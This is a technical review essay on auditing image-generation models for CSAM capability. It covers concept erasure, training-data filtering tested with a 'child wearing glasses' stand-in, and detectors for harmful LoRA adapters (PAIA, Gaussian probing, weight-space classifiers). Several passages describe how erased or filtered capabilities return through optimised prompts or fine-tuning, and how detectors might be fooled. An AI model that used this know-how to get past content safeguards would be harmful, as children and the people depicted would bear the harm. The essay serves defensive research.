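Developers sometimes try to delete a concept from a finished model by adjusting its weights, which takes far less compute than retraining. This is called concept erasure, and the usual check is a small prompt audit. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026), for example, deletes one everyday object at a time, generates 200 images from a single plain prompt naming the object, and counts how many CLIP still classifies as that object.

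Most methods do well on such checks. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) compares several on everyday objects. Before removal, a classifier ranked the requested object among its top five guesses for 97.6% of images. Even the weakest removal method kept the object out of the top five for 88.9% of images and out of first place for 95.5%.

A model that has really lost the concept "vehicle" should also fail to draw a car or a red car. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that the usual tests cover only the concept named for erasure. Its benchmark includes narrower concepts and combinations, and finds failures that earlier benchmarks miss.

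Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish two ways removal might work. It might make the model less likely to generate the concept at all, or it might only interfere with how a prompt guides the model towards it. Plain prompts could fail to produce the concept equally often in both cases, but in the second the model may still be able to generate it. Lu and colleagues therefore add adversarial inputs and internal probes, and examine what the model draws instead of the concept. They find a tension between preserving the rest of the model and resisting adversarial prompts. According to Mai and colleagues, a capability that developers thought they had removed can also return when someone uses the model for a different kind of image task.

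Similarly, Kowalczuk's group found that the original captions no longer produced memorised images, but other inputs recovered most of them. Filtering the training data has had similar problems. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 left out images that scored high for explicit content, but researchers later found that its models could still generate such content.

A clean result is therefore evidence about the prompts and the kind of use that the testers tried, so 200 harmless images from one plain prompt barely test a developer's claim. The result is more convincing if the testers seriously tried to bring the concept back and failed, though Kale and colleagues regard even the best removal methods as offering only probabilistic guarantees.

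### Filtering out children, tested with glasses

A stand-in concept is a harmless one that researchers study in place of CSAM. Creţu and colleagues used one to test child-safety organisations' recommendation to remove pictures of children from training sets that also contain adult sexual content, so that a model never learns both. Several large AI companies have pledged to follow recommendations of this kind. The team chose "a child wearing glasses", with glasses standing in for sexual content, partly because glasses also change how recognisable a person is.

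They started with two public collections of captioned images, CC3M (2.3 million images) and LAION-Face (34.3 million images with faces). For each, they trained one model on the full collection and another on what was left after filtering out images of children, keeping the other training settings the same.

On labelled samples, the filter detected 93.9% of the images of children in CC3M and 87.3% of those in LAION-Face. It also wrongly flagged 35% of the images without children in the CC3M sample. The team estimates that at least 9,800 images of children remained in the filtered CC3M and about 519,000 in the filtered LAION-Face.

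The researchers then generated images with several prompting strategies and paid people to judge whether each image showed a child wearing glasses. An image counted as a success if the rater was at least slightly confident that it showed one. With prompts built from a template, the filtered CC3M model needed 12 queries for a 95% chance of success and the filtered LAION-Face model needed 9. Automatically optimised prompts reduced these numbers to 9 and 7.

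According to the formula, 12 queries means that roughly 22% to 24% of the images were successes. Filtering made raters significantly less confident than they were with the unfiltered models. It also raised the average perceived age of the children from about 7.5 to about 15, which the success rate alone doesn't measure.

Creţu and colleagues take the lower numbers for LAION-Face as a sign that filtering will protect even less at the scale of commercial models. That seems likely, but the comparison is weak evidence for it because the datasets differ in more than size. LAION-Face contains only pictures with faces, and the filter missed about twice as large a share of the children in it.

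Fine-tuning removed most of the remaining protection. The fine-tuned CC3M model needed only one more query than the unfiltered one, and the fine-tuned LAION-Face model needed the same number.

In a final experiment, the team used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to simulate a perfectly filtered model. The missing concept was the Pokémon character Sprigatito, which they assumed was too new to appear in the training data. They tried the name and 20 descriptions, five times each, and never got the character. After they fine-tuned the model on 200 pictures, 87 of 100 images showed Sprigatito wearing glasses. A prompt audit of the original model would have correctly found that it did not produce the character, but would not have shown what a fine-tuned version could do.

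### Two attributes the model never saw together

The filtered collections in that study still contained many children, some presumably wearing glasses, so the models may have seen the combination during training. Kale and colleagues ruled this out in a smaller experiment. They trained models on 4,000 celebrity photographs of blonde people without glasses, plus between 64 and 4,000 photographs of people with glasses who weren't blonde. No training image had both attributes, yet the models generated blonde people wearing glasses.

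The share of generated images with both attributes depended heavily on the number of photographs with glasses. It was about 0.1% with 750 such photographs and 1.5% with 1,000.

These figures measure propensity, or how readily the combination appears without special effort. The team also measured capability, using a sampling procedure meant to bring the combination out. That test used black hair instead of blonde. With 250 photographs with glasses, 27% of images had both attributes, and with 64 photographs, about 9% did. The change of hair colour makes the two sets of figures hard to compare exactly, but the gap is so large that the sampling procedure probably explains most of it. An auditor who looked only at ordinary output could easily conclude that a model was incapable of producing a combination that would appear in about a quarter of its images under different sampling.

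Kale and colleagues see some hope for partial data cleaning, because combinations became much rarer below a threshold of 64 photographs. But it would be hard to clean a collection of billions until fewer than 64 remained. The models were also small, with 295 million parameters and 128×128-pixel images, and nobody knows how the threshold changes in larger ones.

### What unmodified models produce by accident

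Göller and Steinebach's *Systematic Analysis of the Unintentional CSAM-Generation-Potential of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) covers six prominent image generators that nobody had tuned for abuse. The researchers generated 400,000 erotic images, according to *AI image generators unintentionally produce images of minors* (2026), a summary from ATHENE, the German cybersecurity centre where they work. Every prompt explicitly asked for adults, but all six models produced images of people whom age-estimation software classified as minors, with the share reaching up to 36%.

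The 36% is the highest figure, not an average, and it depends on the age-estimation software. A synthetic person has no true age, and an estimator that is off by a few years will classify many young adults as children. The finding that all six models did this is more robust than any of the percentages.

An auditor who prompts a model only for explicit images of adults, whether to test for NCII or to check a platform's rules on adult content, might create illegal images by accident. ATHENE notes that even unintentional possession can be a criminal offence in Germany.

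### Why capability doesn't show harmful tuning

A model can acquire a harmful capability by combining lawful concepts that are common in general training data. An auditor therefore has to compare an uploaded model with its base model, and a small difference means little.

Suppose an auditor runs the same 200 prompts on the base model and the uploaded one, and gets 30 explicit images of adults from the first and 36 from the second. Even if the models behave identically, a gap at least this large will appear by chance about four times in ten. A jump from 30 to 120 would be clear evidence that the fine-tuning changed the model's behavior.

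Propensity, meaning how readily a model produces harmful material relative to other content, is probably the better thing to compare. Mai and colleagues suggest measuring it, although the existing methods come mostly from work on language models. If an adapter gives explicit images in response to neutral prompts, and its base model gives ordinary ones, someone has very likely trained the adapter on explicit material. This comparison doesn't distinguish an adapter for lawful adult images from one for CSAM, and an auditor can't lawfully settle the question by generating more images.

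### How far stand-in results transfer

Experiments that use children wearing glasses as a stand-in for CSAM assume that the results carry over to CSAM, which nobody has been able to check. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge this. Nearly all their images show faces, the bodies in them are clothed, and CSAM is more complex than a child wearing glasses. Even the unfiltered model might need a much larger training set to produce a more realistic stand-in.

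The real combination could be harder for a model to generate than the stand-in. Glasses look much the same on a child as on an adult, but a model that has only seen sexual content involving adults might associate it closely with adult bodies. The real combination could also be easier, because investigators have found actual CSAM in datasets used to train popular models, and a model trained on those datasets may not need to combine separate concepts. Göller and Steinebach's results suggest that the real combination does occur in practice, but they can't show that it came from combining separate concepts, because nobody controlled what those six models were trained on.

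Mai and colleagues raise two further doubts, which apply to detectors as well as defences. A model's weights may represent the target concept differently from the stand-in, and offenders may customise models in ways that researchers' substitutes don't imitate. A detector could score perfectly on adapters trained on harmless concepts, or on lawful adult nudity, and still fail on adapters trained on the harmful material it was built to detect.

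Stand-in concepts are more useful for showing that a defence fails than for showing that it works. If a filter can't stop a model from putting glasses on a child, its developer should have to explain why it would stop something worse. If it does stop the glasses, the result covers only that combination and the prompts tested. Creţu and colleagues similarly argue that needing only a handful of queries to get past a defence is enough to reject it, but no particular number proves it sufficient against people who are highly motivated and can share computing costs.

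A detector or defence that worked on several stand-ins, especially if some were plainly harder to generate than others, would deserve more confidence than one tested on glasses alone. Even then, someone has to compare the stand-ins with the real material at least once. Mai and colleagues propose that organisations with legal authority to test should repeat the stand-in experiments on real material, which would show which stand-ins predict the real results.

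## Detecting harmful fine-tuning from a model's response to reference images and noise

An auditor who is not allowed to look at a suspect model's output can still measure how fine-tuning changed the model internally. One method, PAIA, can look for a particular person or character by comparing how well the tuned model and its base model denoise a few pictures of that subject, which the auditor must have. Another method, Gaussian probing, needs no pictures. It feeds the model random noise, records its activations, and compares them with those of models whose purpose is already known, which must include harmful adapters.

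### Comparing two models on the same pictures

Yuan and colleagues introduced PAIA (Prompt-Agnostic Image-Free Auditing) in *What Lurks Within?* "Image-free" means the auditor generates no images, but they still need about ten existing pictures of the subject. These don't have to be the ones the uploader used. PAIA makes the same comparison as the membership tests that use a base model, but for a whole subject instead of one training image.

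The auditor adds noise to each picture and measures how much fine-tuning changed the denoising error:

C_t = E[‖ε_W'(z_t, p) − ε‖² − ‖ε_W(z_t, p) − ε‖²]

Here W is the base weights, W' is the fine-tuned weights, and p is a prompt describing the picture. The average is over the pictures of the subject. Yuan and colleagues then divide by the base model's error so they can compare different noise steps.

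Suppose fine-tuning lowers a model's error on photographs of one actor from 0.100 to 0.088, a drop of 12%, and on photographs of other actors from 0.100 to 0.098, a drop of 2%. Fine-tuning on faces may improve the model a little on all faces, but the much larger drop for one actor suggests that the adapter learned that actor in particular.

### Coping with an unknown prompt

The network needs a prompt as well as a picture, and the auditor rarely knows the words the uploader trained with. Yuan and colleagues collected metadata for 100,200 Civitai adapters, and most listed no trigger words. The auditor therefore uses ordinary captioning software to describe each picture, and PAIA limits how much the wording can affect the result.

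Prompts have the most influence early in generation, when the noise is high and the layout of the picture is still open. Yuan and colleagues explain this through the cross-attention weights. If S_i is the list of weights that image position i gives to the words of the prompt, part of the layer's sensitivity to the prompt depends on the matrix

diag(S_i) − S_i·S_iᵀ

If two words share the attention equally, each diagonal entry is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. If their weights are 0.99 and 0.01, each entry is about 0.01, so a slightly different prompt hardly shifts the attention. In the team's models, attention became more concentrated as generation went on, and this matrix shrank towards zero.

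Their attention measurements are stronger evidence that the prompt stops mattering than the derivation is. The attention they measured was on the marker that opens every prompt. CLIP's text encoder processes text from left to right, so the marker's vector is the same whatever words follow it, and attention on it brings in nothing specific to the prompt. The derivation alone would also allow all the attention to go to an ordinary word, and changing that word would still change the output.

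Using only the late steps would avoid the prompt problem, but the early steps distinguish subjects better, because a model settles the general structure of a picture before its textures. PAIA uses both halves of the process and changes the weights between them:

- For t ≤ T/2, the late and less noisy steps, the auditor computes C_t with the fine-tuned model as it is.
- For t > T/2, the early and noisier steps, the auditor replaces W' with W'', which has the fine-tuned weights everywhere except in the cross-attention layers. Those keep their base values.

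In the early steps, both models then process the prompt with identical cross-attention weights, so even if the prompt is worded wrongly, any difference in error comes from fine-tuning's changes to the other layers. Using identical weights discards whatever the adapter stored in cross-attention, but Yuan and colleagues found that it improved detection in most of their tests. Automatic captions worked almost as well as the original training prompts, and even an empty prompt worked only slightly worse.

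### Deciding what counts as unusual

Ten pictures are too few to learn a cutoff for the error changes. In PAIA, the auditor therefore computes the changes for unrelated pictures, whose subjects the adapter presumably doesn't know, and fits an isolation forest to them. The paper gives both 100 and 200 as the number of pictures, and finds 120 sufficient. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random values and counts how many splits it takes to separate each case from the rest. Unusual cases take fewer splits. If the suspected subject's error changes are unusual, the auditor concludes that the adapter has learned that subject.

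An isolation forest flags anything unusual in either direction, so it could also flag an adapter that made the model much worse at a subject. An auditor should therefore check that the error fell.

Accuracy depends heavily on the choice of algorithm. Two other common outlier detectors performed nearly as well as the isolation forest. Another two missed nothing but flagged so many unrelated subjects that their overall accuracy was between 53% and 73%.

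### How accurate PAIA is

For the controlled tests, Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on pictures of 50 celebrities (about 20 each) and 10 cartoon characters (417 each on average). They trained LoRA adapters on half the pictures and kept the rest for auditing. Each adapter was trained on one, two or three subjects, and the number of subjects made little difference to the results. The paper reports 320 controlled models, but the groups it describes add up to 240.

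The alternatives in the table first find a prompt, then generate images and classify them. PEZ and UnlearnDiff are programs that search for effective prompts.

| Method | Accuracy, celebrities | Accuracy, cartoons | Seconds per subject, celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIA | 92% | 92% | 483 for the first, 54 for each further one |
| PEZ with an image classifier | 75% | 77% | 1,162 |
| UnlearnDiff with an image classifier | 58% | 60% | 2,010 |
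| Automatic caption with an image classifier | 53% | 79% | 75 |

PAIA's recall was 94% for celebrities and 100% for cartoon characters. The other published figures fit a test with equal numbers of true and innocent cases, which would make the false positive rate 10% for celebrities and 16% for cartoon characters. Those rates would be far too high for removing models automatically, even with an accuracy of 92%.

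According to the paper's summary, PAIA cuts auditing time by a factor of 18 to 40. That roughly matches a comparison of the prompt searches with the 54-second figure, which leaves out the time spent on the unrelated pictures. The model's errors on those pictures depend on its weights, so an auditor has to measure them for every upload and can reuse them only to check the same upload for another subject. For a platform that checks each new adapter for one subject, the relevant figure is 483 seconds, which makes PAIA about two to four times faster than the prompt searches. At 5,000 uploads a day, checking each for one subject would keep about 28 such GPUs busy, and each additional subject would need about three more.

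Some adapters in the controlled tests had mismatched triggers, meaning that the uploader's word for the subject was unrelated to it. PAIA's accuracy on these adapters was 94% for celebrities and 92% for cartoons, no worse than with ordinary triggers. Yuan and colleagues suspect that models memorise subjects more strongly when the trigger is odd. The result is encouraging, but the mismatches were simple word substitutions, and the team did not test uploaders who deliberately train a model to defeat an audit.

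PAIA also did well on real uploads. The test covered popular Stable Diffusion 1.5 adapters from Civitai, excluding those that taught only a style or repeated a subject, and used ten pictures of each adapter's subject and ten unrelated ones.

| Subject | Adapters | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 174 | 94.0% | 93.1% | 5.2% |
| Cartoons | 145 | 96.9% | 96.6% | 2.8% |
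| Video games | 192 | 95.8% | 97.4% | 5.7% |
| Films | 179 | 92.7% | 93.9% | 8.4% |

These add up to 690 adapters, though the paper's summary gives 771. The last column again assumes equal numbers of true and innocent cases. Many of the mistakes involved closely related subjects, such as two characters from *Star Wars* or two characters by the same artist. The team chose popular adapters with one clear subject. A little-used adapter trained on a confused mixture of pictures would probably be harder to assess.

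### What a match shows about a person, and why CSAM is different

PAIA is suitable when someone suspects that an uploaded model generates intimate images of them. They can give the platform ten ordinary photographs of themselves, and nobody has to generate a new image of them or guess the trigger word. The comparison pictures should again show similar people, because related subjects cause mistakes. If the platform used landscapes instead, it might find only that the adapter was trained on faces.

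A match would show that the adapter probably learned this person or someone who looks very similar. It would not show that the adapter produces intimate images, since people also make adapters for ordinary portraits. The platform could run a second comparison using lawful adult images of consenting performers. If both comparisons were positive, the adapter would deserve urgent attention, though the uploader might still have trained it on ordinary photographs of one person and explicit photographs of others. That difference would matter for a claim about what was in the training set, but may not matter for a rule based on what the model can produce.

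Yuan and colleagues leave detection with several adapters loaded together to future work. An auditor who tests each adapter separately could miss a combination in which one supplies a person's likeness and another supplies the explicit content.

Almost no one could legally use PAIA to detect fine-tuning on CSAM, because the ten reference images would themselves be illegal material. Suriyakumar and colleagues give this as their reason for developing a different method. An organisation with legal authority to hold known abuse images could in principle run PAIA, but a hosting platform could not. PAIA may also work less well on CSAM. Yuan and colleagues tested it on subjects that look much the same from one picture to the next, such as a single cartoon character. Abuse images as a category vary much more, so fine-tuning on some of them may lower the error on others by much less.

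Mathematicians worked on the same problem at a study group in Bristol, part of a workshop series in which academics tackle questions from companies. The problem statement, ESGI's *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models*, came from CameraForensics, a Bristol company. The company asked for image-free methods of inferring which concepts dominated a model's training data, without knowing how the uploader trained or prompted the model. It restricted experiments to harmless subjects such as food and vehicles, and warned against confusing capability with intent.

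*Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (Budd, Joshi and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a framework with four parts: embedding analysis, trajectory classification, inspection of the parameters and neural network encoding. The paper leaves controlled experiments to future work, so the framework has no error rates yet. Using several kinds of evidence is sensible if their errors are at least partly independent, but nobody has measured whether they are.

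### Probing a model with random noise

Gaussian probing, which Suriyakumar and colleagues published in April 2026, replaces the reference pictures with random noise. "Gaussian" refers to the bell-curve distribution from which the noise is drawn. The procedure has four steps:

1. Load the adapter with its base model and feed in a batch of random latents, using the same random seed for every adapter.
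2. Run the network at 30 noise steps, stopping each time at a chosen inner layer, and record the activations there.
3. Average the activations over the noise inputs and the steps. Each adapter is now represented by one list of numbers per layer.
4. Train a linear classifier on adapters whose type is known, then apply it to new ones.

A linear classifier multiplies each number in the list by a learned weight, adds up the results and picks the class with the highest total. In symbols, the list for an adapter with weight change Δ is

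Ψ(Δ) = (1/m)·[H(Δ; ν_1) + H(Δ; ν_2) + … + H(Δ; ν_m)]

where ν_1 to ν_m are the random inputs and H is the layer's activation averaged over the 30 steps. The controlled experiments used m = 1,024. At 512 inputs and 30 steps, an audit takes 15,360 partial runs of the network, about as many runs as a 50-step sampler with guidance needs to make 150 images.

The process never uses a prompt or produces a finished picture, two points Suriyakumar stressed in an interview with Zewe for the MIT news article *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*. The team also chose not to search for the noise inputs that would best reveal harmful adapters, although related methods do this. Such a search might find inputs that would make the model generate CSAM, and looking for them might count as intent to generate it. The team instead uses random noise, which is probably less sensitive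 but legally safer.

### Why noise can reveal what a model was trained on

A model's response to noise depends on whether someone trained it on explicit pictures. Generation always starts from noise, so the network's first response is already a step towards the kind of picture it tends to make.

A linear approximation makes the argument more precise. If the weight change is small, the activations change roughly in proportion to it:

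H(Δ; ν) ≈ H(0; ν) + J_ν·Δ

J_ν is a table of how strongly each activation responds to each weight when the input is ν. Averaging over the noise gives

Ψ(Δ) ≈ Ψ(0) + J·Δ

where J is the average of those tables. The first term is the base model's own response, which is the same for every adapter on that base model. The remaining differences between adapters come from their weight changes, and a change counts for more if it has more effect on the activations. If training on explicit pictures tends to push the activations in a common direction, a linear classifier can find that direction.

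For example, suppose a single artificial neuron outputs w·ν when that is positive and 0 otherwise, where ν is standard Gaussian noise. Its average output is about 0.40·w. If fine-tuning raises w from 1 to 1.2, the average rises from 0.40 to 0.48, even though the input carries no information. Without the cut-off at zero, the positive and negative outputs would cancel and the average would be 0 for both weights, so the method works here only because the neuron is non-linear.

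The paper includes a proof that the averages converge as the number of noise inputs grows, and that a suitable classifier then makes no mistakes if a clear gap separates the averages for harmful and harmless adapters. The proof assumes this gap, so whether it exists for real adapters has to be tested experimentally. Averaging could also hide the gap, because behaviour that appears only under narrow conditions may barely change a model's average response to noise.

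### Does the classifier recognise content or datasets?

In the controlled study, Suriyakumar and colleagues trained about 1,000 adapters on harmless images and about 1,000 on adult sexual images. They used three base models: Stable Diffusion 1.5, the larger SDXL 1.0, and FLUX.1-dev, a newer model that uses a transformer and flow matching. They randomly chose each adapter's rank, learning rate, number of training images and number of steps so that the classifier couldn't tell the two classes apart by their training settings.

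Classification was almost perfect when the training and test sets contained adapters fine-tuned on the same datasets. This is a little surprising because each adapter was trained for 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 steps. If each length was equally likely, a quarter of the adapters had only one step of training, which would barely change the images a model makes. The classifier may have succeeded partly by recognising traces of particular datasets.

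The harder leave-dataset-out test excludes an entire harmless dataset and an entire adult dataset from the classifier's training, then tests the classifier on adapters from those two datasets. Gaussian probing still separated the harmless adapters from the adult ones well, though a classifier that used the weights directly did better on two of the three base models.

To find out what each method had learned, the team trained classifiers to distinguish individual pairs of datasets. A method that responds to content should separate a harmless dataset from an adult one, but do no better than chance on two harmless datasets or two adult ones. Gaussian probing showed this pattern on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX, with high AUROC between classes and AUROC near 0.5 within each class. On SDXL, it seemed to use both content and dataset identity.

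This is good evidence that the method can broadly distinguish harmless from adult content. But the probe can barely tell two adult collections apart, so it may also miss finer distinctions. For a child-safety screen, distinguishing lawful adult material from CSAM matters far more than distinguishing landscapes from nudity.

Detection also depends on which parts of the model the auditor examines. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, some adapters change only the text encoder, and adding measurements from that encoder raised recall by 28 percentage points over using the best single part of the model alone. The gains on SDXL and FLUX were smaller. No single layer was best on every measure, so the team combined predictions from several. An auditor who applies the method to a new kind of generator will have to choose the layers again.

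### Changing the size of the weight update

In a sample of about 1,000 SDXL adapters from Civitai, those for adult content tended to have higher ranks and learning rates, which suggests larger weight changes. A classifier could score well by measuring the size of the weight changes rather than their content, but it would then fail on adapters trained with different settings.

The team tested this by training classifiers on ordinary adapters and then applying them to versions in which every adapter's weight changes had the same size. Gaussian probing's AUROC rose from 0.924 on the ordinary adapters to 0.943 on the equal-size versions. The AUROC of the classifier that took the weights directly as input fell from 0.920 to 0.832.

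The size of that fall is uncertain, because the paper's confidence interval of 0.832 ± 0.095 extends to 0.927, above the original score. The small rise for Gaussian probing is probably noise too. Suriyakumar and colleagues also describe the rescaled adapters as working just as before, but the size of an update normally affects how strongly an adapter acts. The test still shows that Gaussian probing doesn't simply measure size, but it provides little evidence of how well the method would work against other kinds of manipulation, which the team leaves to future research.

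The community labels are also imperfect. The team found adult adapters by searching for keywords and checking that at least one gallery image was explicit. They drew the harmless ones at random from a version of Civitai that excludes adult content. A mislabelled adapter counts against a detector that classified it correctly, so an AUROC of about 0.92 may understate how well the method works. Collecting the two groups differently could also have made them easier to separate.

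### The test on real CSAM adapters

Suriyakumar and colleagues tested their method on adapters specialised for CSAM, through organisations authorised to hold them. Nearly all other research on detecting harmful models relies on stand-in concepts. The researchers did not possess the adapters or see any abuse images, and they withhold how the adapters were found and verified.

The comparison set contained around 1,000 harmless and adult adapters from Civitai. The classifier had to label each adapter as harmless, adult or CSAM.

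| Base model | CSAM adapters | Noise inputs per adapter | CSAM adapters caught | Range for true recall (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 512 | 18 | 81% to 100% |
| SDXL 1.0 | 34 | 512 | 34 | 90% to 100% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 4 | 74 | 95% to 100% |

Zewe describes this as 100 percent accuracy, but the 100% is recall. Accuracy would also count the innocent adapters that the classifier flagged.

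The last column comes from a standard calculation. If the true recall is R, the chance of catching n adapters out of n is Rⁿ. The lower end of the 95% interval is the value of R at which this chance is only 2.5%:

Rⁿ = 0.025, so R = 0.025^(1/n)

For n = 18 this gives about 0.81, so a detector that misses almost one harmful adapter in five would catch all 18 about once in 40 attempts. For n = 74 the lower limit is about 0.95. To show recall above 99% by the same standard, the team would need to test 368 harmful adapters without a miss.

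These ranges also assume that the adapters are independent and typical of those in circulation. Offenders may share several versions of one adapter, or one person may have made many of them with the same settings. If near-copies ended up in both the training and test sets, the classifier would easily detect the ones in the test set, and the 18 adapters might provide only as much evidence as five or six independent ones. Outsiders can't check this from the published details.

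The team used only four noise inputs for FLUX because it is a larger model and security restrictions limited computation on the CSAM adapters. An average over four random inputs normally varies about 11 times as much as one over 512. Using the same inputs for every adapter removes much of this problem, because the choice of inputs then affects all adapters alike. In a separate check, classifiers could not tell which subset of noise inputs had produced an average, which suggests that the particular inputs matter little. Even so, the largest CSAM sample was tested with by far the fewest noise inputs, so the FLUX result doesn't directly confirm the other two.

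### False alarms, and two versions of the error rate

On Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, the classifier labelled fewer than 1% of harmless adapters as CSAM. Error rates were highest on FLUX, where, according to the paper's text, it labelled 4.21% of harmless adapters and 1.90% of adult ones as CSAM. According to a figure caption, however, it labelled 2% to 4% of *adult* adapters this way. The two would roughly agree if the harmless and adult figures were swapped in the text, but this can't be confirmed from the paper.

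The difference affects how investigators should interpret a result. Suppose police find a FLUX adapter on a seized drive, and other evidence suggests it is equally likely to be for CSAM or for lawful adult images. If the false positive rate for adult adapters is 1.90%, a CSAM label raises the odds that the adapter is for CSAM from 1:1 to about 53:1. If the rate is 4.21%, the odds rise to about 24:1. Either result would justify further investigation, but neither is strong enough to be the only evidence against someone. On a hosting platform, where harmful adapters are a much smaller share of uploads, even a 2% false positive rate could make most flags wrong.

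Suriyakumar and colleagues treat flags on harmless adapters as mistakes but suggest that some flagged adult adapters were trained partly on CSAM. This is possible because nobody had verified the contents of the Civitai sample. But we can't credit the detector with finding hidden CSAM until someone independently confirms that it was there. Until then, the cautious course is to count these flags as false positives and refer the adapters to an organisation that can investigate them.

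### What might explain the perfect recall

Gaussian probing worked better on real adapters than the controlled study would suggest. In that study, it was close to chance at telling one adult dataset from another on two of the three base models. With real adapters, it separated CSAM adapters from adult ones well on all three.

One explanation is that CSAM changes a model's activations distinctively, because it differs from adult content more than two adult collections differ from each other. Another is that the CSAM adapters came from different sources than the Civitai ones. Their makers may have used different training software, settings or starting models, and the classifier may have learned to detect those differences. The team found such differences between harmless and adult adapters on a single platform, and they could easily be larger between Civitai uploads and adapters obtained through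 authorised organisations. The team equalised training conditions for the adult-content experiments but could not lawfully do the same for CSAM.

If the second explanation is right, the detector might still catch many adapters from the same communities, but it would fail when those communities changed their methods. It might also wrongly flag harmless adapters made with the same tools.

Authorised organisations could test this without training anything on abuse material. They could collect harmless and adult adapters from the places where they found the CSAM ones, and check whether the classifier still separates the three groups. They could also train the classifier only on CSAM adapters found before a certain date and test it on those found later, preferably made by different people. Finally, they could test it on adapters trained on ordinary, lawful pictures of children, because a classifier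 that had only learned to recognise childlike features would flag those too.

Gaussian probing also requires known harmful adapters for each base model. Activations in FLUX and Stable Diffusion differ in meaning and dimension, so each model needs its own classifier, trained on labelled CSAM adapters for that model. When developers release a new generator, platforms will have no such examples until offenders have made some and investigators have found them. An authorised organisation could train the classifier and share it with platforms, since it consists of numerical weights and contains no images.

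Some organisations may already be preparing to use the method with Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit that took part in the research. The team has asked anyone who finds a way around the method to report it privately and publish only after users have received a fix. The team also plans to test more adapters and to study whether the method can detect harmful capabilities in base models, where there is no separate adapter to examine and there are far fewer labelled examples to learn from.

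## Detecting harmful fine-tuning from the weights alone

A platform that receives an adapter could try to classify the file without running any model. This would take much less compute than Gaussian probing, which needs a GPU and thousands of partial runs of the network for each adapter. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute published a method of this kind in July 2026. It works very well on adapters for harmless subjects, but they have not tested it on adapters trained on CSAM.

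### Treating weights as data

An adapter is a long list of numbers, and a classifier trained on enough labelled adapters can learn which numbers go with which training images. *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models* (2024) trained linear classifiers on the weights of adapters that had each learned one face, and separated them by attributes such as sex. Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adapters as Data* that the collection held about 65,000 adapters but only 9,256 people. A random split therefore puts near-copies of one person's adapter in both the training and test sets, so a classifier can score well by recognising the person rather than the attribute.

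In *A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures*, Liu, Takikawa and Jacobson (2024) trained 30 adapters for each of 140 painters, using 15 paintings per adapter. They flattened each adapter into a list of numbers and compressed the lists with principal component analysis, which keeps the combinations of numbers that vary most. Adapters for the same painter clustered together, and on new adapters the clusters matched the painters with a score of 96.5%, where 0 is chance and 100% is perfect. The best image-comparison software scored 89.0%, even with access to the original paintings.

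All those adapters had the same rank and training settings. When the Institute's team repeated the procedure on its own, more varied collection, the AUROC was only 0.673, even after it limited the test to adapters of one rank.

Duszenko and Bielak (2025), in *Towards weight-space interpretation of Low-Rank Adapters for Diffusion Models*, tried to identify which of ten kinds of subject, such as dogs, airplanes or fruit, an adapter had learned. With 1,000 adapters, the weights of a single cross-attention layer gave 97% accuracy, while a compressed version of all the layers gave 42%. The best layer was one that computes the values V. With 50,000 adapters, five summary statistics per adapter (the mean, standard deviation, median, minimum and maximum) gave 93% accuracy, the same as the full weights. This result is hard to believe, because the same statistics calculated separately for every layer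 gave only 64%, even though they contain nearly all of that information and much more.

Their test on harmful content used 160 adapters, half trained on explicit pictures, and the classifier reached 98% accuracy from one layer's raw weights. But the explicit pictures were anime and manga, and the neutral ones came from ImageNet, which is mostly photographs, so the classifier may have learned to tell drawings from photographs. The test set also had only 32 adapters, and the team chose the best layer by its score in the evaluation.

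Another problem with raw LoRA weights is that different weights can represent the same update. An adapter stores two matrices, B and A, but only their product, BA, affects the model. Doubling every number in B and halving every number in A leaves BA unchanged, and infinitely many other pairs give the same product. In *W2T*, Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this on classifiers, using Stable Diffusion 1.4 adapters trained on faces with particular attributes. Three standard neural networks that took B and A directly as input had AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.61. The paper's method, also called W2T, first converts each update to a form that depends only on BA, and it reached 0.90. On adapters for birds with particular traits, the standard networks were at chance and W2T reached 0.74.

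### The leading direction of an update

The Institute's method, which Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, describe, also starts from the product. It uses the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple terms:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

ΔW is the weight change BA. In each term, v is the input direction that the term responds to, u is the direction it adds to the layer's output, and σ is its strength. The u and v vectors have length 1, and the terms run from strongest to weakest. The method keeps only u₁, the output direction of the strongest term:

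1. Compute u₁ for every cross-attention update that all the adapters share. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, these are the 16 matrices that compute the values V.
2. Choose the signs consistently, because u₁ and −u₁ are equally valid answers.
3. Join the 16 vectors into one list of 12,480 numbers.
4. Train a simple classifier on the lists from labelled adapters, then apply it to new ones.

The length of u₁ depends on the layer's output size, not on the adapter's rank, so adapters of any rank give lists of the same length. All of this can run on an ordinary processor.

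To see why u₁ should reveal the subject, suppose that fine-tuning teaches a layer one rule: when a cue a appears in the input, add a direction w to the output. With strength γ, the update is

ΔW = γwaᵀ

and for an input x it adds

ΔWx = γ(aᵀx)w

The number aᵀx measures how much of the cue is in x, and the result is a multiple of w for every input. Dividing w and a by their lengths gives the decomposition, which has a single term of strength |γ|·‖w‖·‖a‖. So u₁ is w scaled to length 1, up to sign, and does not depend on the strength or the cue.

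For example, let w = (3, 4), a = (2, 1) and γ = 1. The update is the matrix with rows (6, 3) and (8, 4). Since w has length 5, u₁ is (0.6, 0.8), and the strength σ₁ is about 11.2. Halving every entry of this matrix gives rows (3, 1.5) and (4, 2). σ₁ falls to about 5.6, but u₁ is unchanged.

Changing the cue to a = (1, −2) gives rows (3, −6) and (4, −8), and u₁ is still (0.6, 0.8). But the two updates written out as lists, (6, 3, 8, 4) and (3, −6, 4, −8), are at right angles, so someone comparing the raw weights would conclude that they had nothing in common.

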